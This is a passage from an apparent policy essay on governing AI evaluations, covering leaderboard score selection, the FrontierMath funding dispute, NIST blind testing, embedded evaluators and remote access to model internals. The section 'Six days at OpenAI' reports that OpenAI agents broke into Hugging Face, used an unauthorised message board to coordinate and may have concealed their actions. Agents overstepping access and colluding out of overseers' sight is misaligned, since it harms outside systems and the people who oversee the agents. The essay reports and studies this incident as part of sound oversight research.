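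*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the board. Their central finding was that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

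Choosing the best of several scores can raise a developer's result even if every version is identical. Each score is the model's true rating plus random error, because only a limited number of people vote. The highest score has probably benefited from luck, and that benefit is likely to be larger when there are more entries. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, luck alone would put the better of two copies about 6 points above the true rating on average, and the best of 27 copies about 21 points above it. Versions that differ can give a developer a wider range of scores to choose from. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

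Developers also received very unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. One reason was that the site showed some companies' models more often than others. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of contests, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Private testing widened the gap. When Cohere went from testing one variant to testing three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

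The prompts are useful to developers because users repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. Singh and colleagues trained one base model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate against a rival model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly.

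The operators, now called Arena, disputed much of this. They calculated that a developer gains about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. They said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. They also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and that ArenaHard uses an AI model as its judge, so it can't show a gain in human votes.

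Arena is probably closer to right about the size of the effect. The simulations by Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures (about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, about 50 from 20 in another), and the result depends on how much spread between variants they assumed. New votes do dilute early luck, so a model with 3,000 lucky votes and 3,000 new ones keeps roughly half its undeserved gain. Arena is also right that the ArenaHard evidence is indirect. Rankings on ArenaHard normally match those on the site closely, but they may not for a model trained on the site's data.

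The overlapping margins are a weaker defence, since a developer that picks its best score is exploiting random error. The two sides also differ little on data shares. Arena put open models at 40.9%, and the critics' total is about 39%. The 8.8% that Arena attributed to its critics covers only fully open-source models and leaves out open-weight ones.

In a separate episode, Meta did tune a model for the voters, entering a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human preferences. In April 2025 the operators published more than 2,000 of its contests and said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a special version (quoted in Willison, 2025).

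Arena has since changed some of its rules. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier found 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing, only 47 of which were officially listed as retired. A privately tested model's score now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, and a developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has started. But developers may still test several private variants, with no stated maximum, and withdraw them. Arena still gives them conversation data from those tests.

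The project has also become a company with AI developers among its customers. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The service draws on feedback from the site's unpaid users, the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion that October. Arena presents itself as a neutral third party. The payments give it a reason to keep large developers happy, though they don't prove that its rankings favour customers. The people who supply the votes can send feedback by email or on GitHub, but they have no vote on the rules under the policy, which fits poorly with Ostrom's third principle, on collective choice.

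### FrontierMath: when one user owns the questions

FrontierMath had the opposite design, with a fixed set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the work, which some of the mathematicians had not known. Epoch said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and conceded that it should have been more open with contributors.

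Epoch's *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025) states that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, also commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. No public evidence shows that it broke the agreement, but other developers and the mathematicians had no way to check. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This score doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the agreement, because the company's earlier result came from a different version of the model, with more computing power and an older set of problems.

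Epoch can use the held-out set to look for cheating. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on those whose solutions Epoch withheld, something is probably wrong. With 50 held-out problems, the comparison is crude. If a model solves a quarter of them, its score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the comparison would miss a modest advantage.

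In Schlager and Ostrom's terms for property rights, one of the test-takers was an owner, while the people who wrote the problems had no say over who saw them. A shared facility could avoid this by telling contributors who is paying before they start and by withholding solutions from any funder whose models will take the test. Both rules are easy to write, though the second may drive away the funders with the most money.

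### Remedies as rules for a commons

Most proposed remedies resemble rules used in irrigation and fishing, which limit what each user takes or require someone to restock. Each remedy addresses a different cause of damage.

| Remedy | Counterpart in a commons | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission quotas | A limit on each user's catch | Choosing the best of many scores | Leaked questions; answers found during the test |
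| Rotating questions | Restocking by members | Questions that have already leaked | Familiar templates; comparing old and new models |
| Blind testing by a public body | A guard who controls access | Developers reading or training on the questions | Who chooses the tests; developers who stay away |
| Item-level release | Accounts that any member can inspect | Faulty questions and suspicious results | Released questions entering training data |

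Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. By the earlier calculation, the best of three identical copies would still gain about 9 points from luck, compared with 21 for the best of 27. A developer could also submit three more the following month. Their other proposal, to publish every score permanently, would help more because readers could see the full range of scores and the number of attempts.

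Rotation is expensive because experts have to keep writing questions. It can also distort rankings. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, four models competed while the mix of tasks gradually changed. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order because its old results no longer reflected the current tasks. A facility that rotates its questions therefore has to rerun some older models on the new ones and pay for the computing time.

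The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a blind-testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in the summer of 2026. In the programme's road map, published in July, NIST (2026) invites two kinds of participant. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and says it will treat both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

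AITE would suit an NGO with good data and no computing power. A hospital network, for example, could supply scans and receive results without running anything itself. The programme also leaves less room for selective publication, since NIST promises in its *AITE Overview* to post results for every submitted system and name the organisation behind it. But it is still small. It started with three tests, on quantum devices, human genome data and images of public emergencies, and with results from one example model. NIST chooses the early data providers by how easy and useful their tests would be to add. It takes models first come, first served, which doesn't by itself stop a developer from submitting many versions. Because participation is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can stay out. Outside groups would also be only authorised users.

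NIST has to hold both the data and the model, so each side must trust it. Cryptography may reduce the need for that trust. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argued in 2025 that existing methods protected evaluators' secrets particularly badly, because testing a closed model usually meant showing its owner the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) described a trial in which Google could not see the test prompts and the testers could not see the model's weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the unreleased prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. Google supplied the secure computing environment as well as the model,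 so testers still depended on the company to take part. But if such a system works as described, a developer need not see the questions used to test its model.

### Would openness make contamination worse?

Item-level release means publishing each question, each model's answer and the score for that answer. Most reports give only an average. One objection is that developers could train their models on the published questions. The experiments on Arena data and rephrased questions suggest that this worry is justified, because models trained on material close to a test do better on that test, sometimes without improving elsewhere.

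The case for releasing models' answers to individual questions is that average scores hide damage to a test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) illustrates this with MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Newer models averaged higher on MMLU-Pro than older models had on MMLU. The averages alone don't show whether the models improved, the test became too easy for them or the questions leaked. With the individual answers, researchers can find and replace faulty or suspicious questions, and others don't have to pay for the same run again. To show that release is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 questions. The paper also proposes that the community record where each question has been used and any reports of contamination.

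This reply is convincing for tests that are already public, as most well-known ones are. Developers can train on those questions whether or not anyone publishes the models' answers, so releasing the answers adds little risk and much information. The reply is much less convincing for a secret test set, because publication causes the loss that secrecy was meant to prevent. Trying to detect training on the questions can't fully make up for that loss, since outsiders often can't establish whether a closed model trained on a given question.

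A facility could therefore keep live questions closed and publish everything about a question when it retires it. Researchers could still learn something from the closed material. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a competition, held from September to November 2026, in which participants submitted code to predict which questions an AI system would get right. The organisers published some data for training and ran the code against responses they had never released. Angulo and colleagues propose that testers attach to each score a record of the precautions taken, with "unknown" as an acceptable entry. This is a smaller step that any tester could take now.

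### How close test sets come to a fishery

Test sets remain the part of a facility closest to a common-pool resource, but unlike a fish stock, which reproduces, a fixed set of questions only shrinks unless someone pays experts to add to it. Chatbot Arena's stream of new prompts renews itself more like a fishery, but its users supply the prompts and developers take most of the benefit. In Ostrom's cases, people who overused a resource usually suffered the consequences themselves. But a developer that overfits its model to a test gets a better ranking, and the harm falls on whoever relies on the score.

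How much each use depletes a test set also depends on how people run the test. A double-blind run may expose almost nothing, in which case many groups can use the same set in turn with little depletion. The main problem is then who controls the testing environment, rather than overuse. For the most capable closed models, that is still usually the company that built them.

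## Access by company permission: embedded evaluators and outside researchers

Even when a double-blind test hides the questions from a developer, the developer still decides whether the test happens. In late 2026, wherever no law required an audit, the company that built a closed model chose which outsiders could examine it closely, what they saw and how much they could publish. A few organisations worked inside companies as embedded evaluators, with access like that of staff. Everyone else had to test the public version as ordinary customers, under the company's terms.

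### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, study how they had done it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also sets out the terms of METR's access, which limited what METR could ask, see and publish.

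Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to analyse the data with OpenAI's models.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for public release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
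4. How did their reasoning change along the way?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and also chose the period, June 26 to July 13. The August inquiry therefore excluded the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also excluded the training that had produced the behaviour, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its planned fixes. It was narrower than an investigation METR had described earlier, which would cover root causes and countermeasures. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, The Decoder reported.

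METR could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to request data and work with what OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. In its draft reports, METR pointed out the gaps in this set. OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and eventually added 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the first set, from agents that had used the main message board. To check the new set, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.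 Other outside investigators could use the same check when a company selects their evidence, but METR had time for it only because OpenAI extended a visit originally planned for two days.

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

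METR says in a footnote that it knew its work might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. Unlike neighbouring irrigators in Valencia, METR and OpenAI do not depend on each other equally. METR needs an invitation to investigate the next incident, while OpenAI can do without METR or choose somebody else. Repeated dealings therefore put most of the pressure on METR.

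### Five conditions and a standard

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set five conditions for a credible arrangement:

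1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them. Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on what they find.
2. Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
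3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
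5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

The August inquiry would have failed at least the last of these, because METR could not search the data itself. It also fell short of the third, since OpenAI could remove any non-public information for any reason.

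The signatories wanted conditions like these to become standard and enforceable. As an example they cited AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for evaluations, and they listed three evaluators as early adopters: METR; SecureBio, which assesses biological risks; and Transluce, which studies AI behaviour. An evaluator can hold itself to a standard by turning down contracts that fall short, but it then loses the access, and the company may find a less demanding firm. AEF-1 will therefore have limited force until AI companies also commit to it or most credible evaluators refuse to work without it.

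The conditions allow ordinary fees. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A fixed fee doesn't depend on the findings of one report, but a company unhappy with the report can decline to buy another. Pooled funding would reduce that pressure but not remove it, because the company could still decline to let the evaluator back in. METR takes no fees from the companies it examines and still felt that pressure in August.

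### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment came much closer to meeting the fifth condition. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

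METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

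Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

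METR still disagreed with Anthropic under these terms. On the same day, it published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had shared a private version of its August report for this review. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

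Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded but cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, so other experts might have read it differently. The estimates that Anthropic allowed METR to publish are also open to interpretation. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Outsiders can test both explanations because the figures are public.

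The letter's third condition covers intellectual property and public safety, so it might well have allowed these redactions, but only for a limited time. Information that could help a rival in November 2026 may be of little use to one two years later, and releasing it then would let other researchers check METR's interpretation.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

While METR was working at Anthropic, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators over publication. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators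 could publish.

The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations, it would have blocked METR's work in August, when its staff made their last visit to OpenAI a few days after the Anthropic assessment had begun. If it applied to individuals, evaluation organisations would mainly have to hire more people. Either way, fewer people would be able to compare companies from the inside.

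*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports but usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

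The sources are anonymous, and the talks were still under way when they spoke. But their account and the companies' replies conflict less than they first seem to. A company can leave an evaluator's conclusions alone and still decide how much evidence the public sees, as the METR reports show. Anthropic's rule for new firms gives the company more control, because a right to approve a report includes a right to block it. The rule also applies to the evaluators whose reputations protect them least.

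OpenAI's first embedded programme followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team with a published size, six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR would study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. Goodfire would analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

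The publication terms are more specific than those of August. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's summary. OpenAI may ask to have confidential information removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It calls this a right to "meta-transparency", meaning openness about the conditions and limits of its own work.

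A separate rule covers what employees tell evaluators. Apollo Research can publish a problem that an employee describes only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so. The rule protects against mistakes and rumours, but it also prevents evaluators from publishing a problem on a candid employee's word alone.

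Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz also argues that it falls short of the pledge, while welcoming the choice of evaluators. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. That wording supports the critics, because an evaluator with access to one training run would need permission to follow a lead into a neighbouring project, as employees can.

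The pilot still gives evaluators more freedom than the seven questions did in August. METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run. But the company chooses the run, so METR could miss problems in other runs.

### Researchers without an invitation

Embedded evaluation is available to only a handful of organisations. The signatories of the September letter acknowledged this and also called for wider access for independent researchers. A university group or NGO that no company has invited usually works through a public account. Only the terms of service govern its relationship with the company, and the company can change them.

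Companies write these terms to stop fraud, copying and misuse, but they can also apply to researchers. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point to bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which deter research when companies interpret them broadly. Almost any serious evaluation collects data automatically, because a script has to send thousands of questions and store the answers. A researcher who tests whether a model will help with a crime sends the same prompts a criminal would.

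A company that objects to a researcher's tests can close their account. Unlike Castellón's fines of a few pennies, suspension stops the research immediately, and a company can impose it without a warning or a smaller penalty first. The researcher can appeal only to the company, which also wrote the rule, detected the breach and has an interest in what the research might reveal. Companies need a fast way to stop real abuse, and many suspensions are no doubt justified. But researchers cannot easily predict which tests will trigger a suspension, so the cautious choice is to leave the riskiest behaviour untested.

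*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper whose proposals Longpre and Appel summarise, recommends a safe harbour, among other things. Under it, a company commits not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its rules for research. The paper includes legal wording that companies could adopt. A safe harbour would remove the penalty that frightens researchers most, and they would know the rules in advance.

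A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts. A small NGO may be more likely to lose its account than to be sued, which would stop it from repeating a test. The company would also still write the research rules and be the first to judge whether someone had broken them. A safe harbour closer to Ostrom's principles would cover suspension as well as lawsuits, with a warning for minor breaches and an appeal to someone outside the company.

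The second proposal concerns what researchers do with the flaws they find. Many don't report them at all, and others tell only one developer even though the same flaw often affects several models. Longpre and Appel recommend a standard report that contains:

- the system and the time of the test
- a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it
- the policies that the behaviour breaches
- tags that help the company decide what to fix first
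- for faulty outputs, a measure of how often they occur

The last item addresses a common weakness in flaw reports, which is that they don't show how often the flaw occurs. The company needs to know whether an alarming answer appears once in ten tries or once in a million. Under the proposal, companies would also accept anonymous reports, stay in contact with the reporter while they fix the flaw, and extend their reward schemes beyond security bugs to safety problems.

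A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive these reports and pass each one to everyone who might need to act on it, including companies that supply data, build systems or host models. This would help with flaws that several models share. Publishing such a flaw immediately could expose companies that had not heard of it, and telling only one developer would leave the others unprotected. The center would handle information that researchers already have, so it would not give anyone deeper access to a model, but it could serve researchers whom no company has invited.

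It is hard to measure how much these problems discourage researchers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* draws on a survey of the Coalition's members, who do not take funding from large technology companies. Of the independent AI researchers surveyed, 72% named "Lack of Transparency from AI Developers" as a major barrier to their work. Among surveyed researchers, 55% said their personal safety was getting worse.

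The Coalition announced these percentages without giving the number of respondents, so their margins of error are unknown. Its members also joined an organisation that campaigns for access, so they may have met more obstacles than other researchers. The two questions also measure different things. AI companies could become more transparent, but the threats to researchers come partly from governments. The Coalition mentions funding cuts and possible deportations in the United States alongside subpoenas from AI companies. The survey is reasonable evidence that secrecy is a common complaint among independent researchers, but it provides little evidence of how often companies suspend accounts or threaten to sue.

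### What the companies want to protect

Part of the companies' case for controlling access appears in an August 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models. The Forum supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts" to confirm a company's own tests, apply different methods, and add expertise the company lacks. It also argues that outside work should complement internal teams, because those teams know their systems best.

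Some of its objections are practical. Few organisations can carry out assessments that are both rigorous and secure. Without technical standards, their results are hard to compare. Repeating a company's tests takes time and computing power, and an exact repeat may be impossible if it would reveal intellectual property or need infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. Detailed documents about a model's safeguards could also help someone get around them.

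Anthropic similarly argues that the public cannot see everything because some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by seeing the confidential material and publishing reasoned conclusions about it.

Customer privacy is the least disputed reason for limits. An evaluator inside an AI company could come across people's private conversations or a client's business documents, and neither those people nor the client agreed to take part in an assessment. The September letter makes an exception for such data. Security is also a strong reason to limit publication, and sometimes access, because each additional person who handles sensitive files adds to the risk of a leak.

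Trade secrets are harder to assess because they can be the same information that outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Reuters quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said this overlap had caused disputes and redactions. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, data on how far AI speeds up research could help a competitor, but it is also central to judging whether the technology is moving too fast to control. Anthropic's wish not to accelerate other developers is partly a safety argument, though it also protects the company's lead.

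These reasons justify keeping some things confidential, but they don't establish that the company should decide which. In Valencia's water court, a syndic with an interest in the case stood aside. Under a similar rule, a company could request a redaction, and someone with clearance and no stake in the outcome would decide whether the reason was good enough. Companies might object that this reviewer would be one more person who could leak. That risk is real, but it is small compared with the risk they already accept when they let a whole evaluation team inside.

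Evaluators' own reliability is also open to question. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field. Weak methods are a reason for a company to be careful about whom it admits, but also a reason to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can find mistakes.

### What Ostrom's principles show about the arrangement

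In this comparison, the resource is access to closed models, and the users are the evaluators and outside researchers who want it. Unlike the farmers Ostrom studied, these users need permission from the company they are investigating, because it supplies the access.

| Principle | In company-permitted access | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Present for embedded evaluators, weak for others | Agreements fix the people, dates and questions; broad terms of service leave outside researchers guessing |
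| 2. Fit with conditions, and benefits matched to contributions | Partly present | Companies adapt access to each assessment, but an evaluator's work earns it no lasting right to return |
| 3. Collective choice | Absent | Evaluators negotiate separately, and outside researchers accept the terms or leave |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | Reversed | The people who watch users' conduct answer to the company under test |
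| 5. Graduated sanctions | Absent | A company can close an account at once, or simply not invite an evaluator back |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Partly present | OpenAI's protocols for its pilot cover disputes; outside researchers can appeal only to the company |
| 7. Right to organise | Present in part | Evaluators can form associations and write standards, but companies need not recognise them |
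| 8. Nested layers | Mostly absent | The Disclosure Coordination Center would be one shared layer, but only for reports of flaws |

The reversal is clearest in monitoring. Some supervision of embedded evaluators is sensible, given the files they handle. But if company employees sit beside the evaluators, the company learns which problems they are pursuing before they have finished, and staff may speak less freely. The field evidence for accountable monitors comes from forests, water and fisheries, so it cannot predict what would happen inside an AI company. It does suggest that it matters whom the monitors report to.

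In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, embedded evaluators and outside researchers are both authorised users, but evaluators have short-term permits and outside researchers have weaker ones. Neither has the independent right to publish that a testing facility would need, although Apollo Research's right to describe its own limits is a useful start.

The Frontier Model Forum's point about the shortage of capable evaluators suggests that a shared facility could bargain for better terms than its members get alone. If a company has promised outside assessment and only a few organisations can provide it credibly, those organisations have leverage. They could insist together on time-limited redactions, an outside reviewer for disputes and a safe harbour for every member, including the small NGOs that no company would invite. Joint terms are plausible because several evaluators have already signed up to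 AEF-1.

This leverage is limited because a company that dislikes the terms can hire a consulting firm outside any such group or withdraw from a voluntary programme. Collective bargaining works only while the company wants the evaluators' approval, and that depends on whether customers, investors or governments would notice if it were missing. The companies made their promises of September 2026 soon after an embarrassing break-in, when they had good reason to want that approval. An evaluation facility that relied on their goodwill would need terms that still applied after public attention had faded.

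## Remote access to model internals: how much does an auditor need?

Companies guard the internals of their models partly because an outsider might copy the weights. But researchers can study a model's internals without holding its weights. They send code to the computer that hosts the model, which runs the code alongside the model and returns only the results they requested. A university group or NGO could therefore run white-box tests on a model it could not afford to run itself. Whether it needs this much access depends on what it wants to find out, and researchers have begun to measure this.

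### How the code reaches the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared research service in the United States, is a working example of remote access to model internals. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the service and its software, NNsight.

A language model consists of a series of layers. Each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. The last layer scores every possible next word. Researchers who study internals read these activations, or change some of them and see how the answer changes. In one example, a user gives a model the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its artificial neurons to a fixed value. The answer then has the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

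An experiment on NDIF takes four steps:

1. The user writes the experiment on an ordinary computer, using an outline of the model that contains no weights.
2. NNsight turns the code into a graph, which lists the user's operations and the points in the model where each one attaches, and sends it to the host.
3. The host, which already has the model loaded, runs it and carries out the user's operations at those points.
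4. The host sends back only the values that the user marked for saving.

Sharing one loaded copy of a model spares each user a large expense, since a model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of graphics memory. Sharing also saved time in tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, where experiments on models with about 3 billion weights or more ran faster remotely than on a conventional research cluster.

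Several NDIF users can share one copy of a model because each user's changes apply only to that user's request and never alter the stored model. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon let researchers run any code, so each of them needed a separate copy. NDIF originally limited the code users could run, but in June 2025 it announced that they could run any code inside an NNsight experiment (NDIF, 2025). This makes the tool easier to use, but the host has to do more to keep users' programs separate.

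### Who runs NDIF and who may use it

In May 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University a $9 million grant to build the service (Northeastern University, 2024). The grant runs for four years, and NSF had committed about $6.2 million of it by October 2025, according to HigherGov, a grants database. The service uses a computing cluster at the University of Illinois.

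In 2026 NDIF offers free access to several models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its sign-up page, *Get Started*, describes them as "open for public use". But according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator may use the NSF-funded computers. An NGO in Nairobi would therefore need a US collaborator, and a US NGO would have to qualify as a research user.

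A team at Northeastern runs the service. An external board of eleven advises it on strategy and researchers' needs, and NDIF lists all eleven as working at universities or their computing centres. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, NDIF's users look like authorised users, since they have no formal role in making the rules. In return for access, NDIF asks them only to cite its paper and send an email when they publish.

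A European pilot shows in more detail what runs short on such a service. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (*eDIF*, 2025) set up an NDIF-compatible server at a university in Ansbach, Germany, and ran a study on it from May 12 to June 25, 2025. Twenty-nine researchers applied and the organisers accepted sixteen, looking for a European affiliation, expertise in model internals, a need for heavy computing and an experiment that would fit on the machines. The server processed requests in the order they arrived. On one day in late June there were more than 700, and it handled most of them successfully.

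The tightest limit was the memory needed to keep models loaded. The three main models needed one, two and five graphics processors, which used all eight on the server. Two models could not share a processor even when half its memory was free, so a researcher who wanted a fourth model needed the organisers to remove one.

Even with a queue for requests, someone has to decide which models the server hosts. That choice affects every user, so under Ostrom's third principle the users would make it together. NDIF may be able to make the choice less contentious through "hot-swapping", which loads models when users ask for them. In autumn 2025 NDIF (2025) recruited researchers for a pilot of hot-swapping, and it planned to let users bring in any model from Hugging Face.

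### Closed models and secure environments

NDIF hosts only models whose developers have released the weights, so nobody can use it to examine the internals of Claude or GPT-6. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities from more than 100 AI safety contributors, puts open models three to twelve months behind the leading closed ones. NDIF can still bring researchers closer to the frontier than most of them have been. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on model internals and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 had used only small, weak models, although much better open ones existed.

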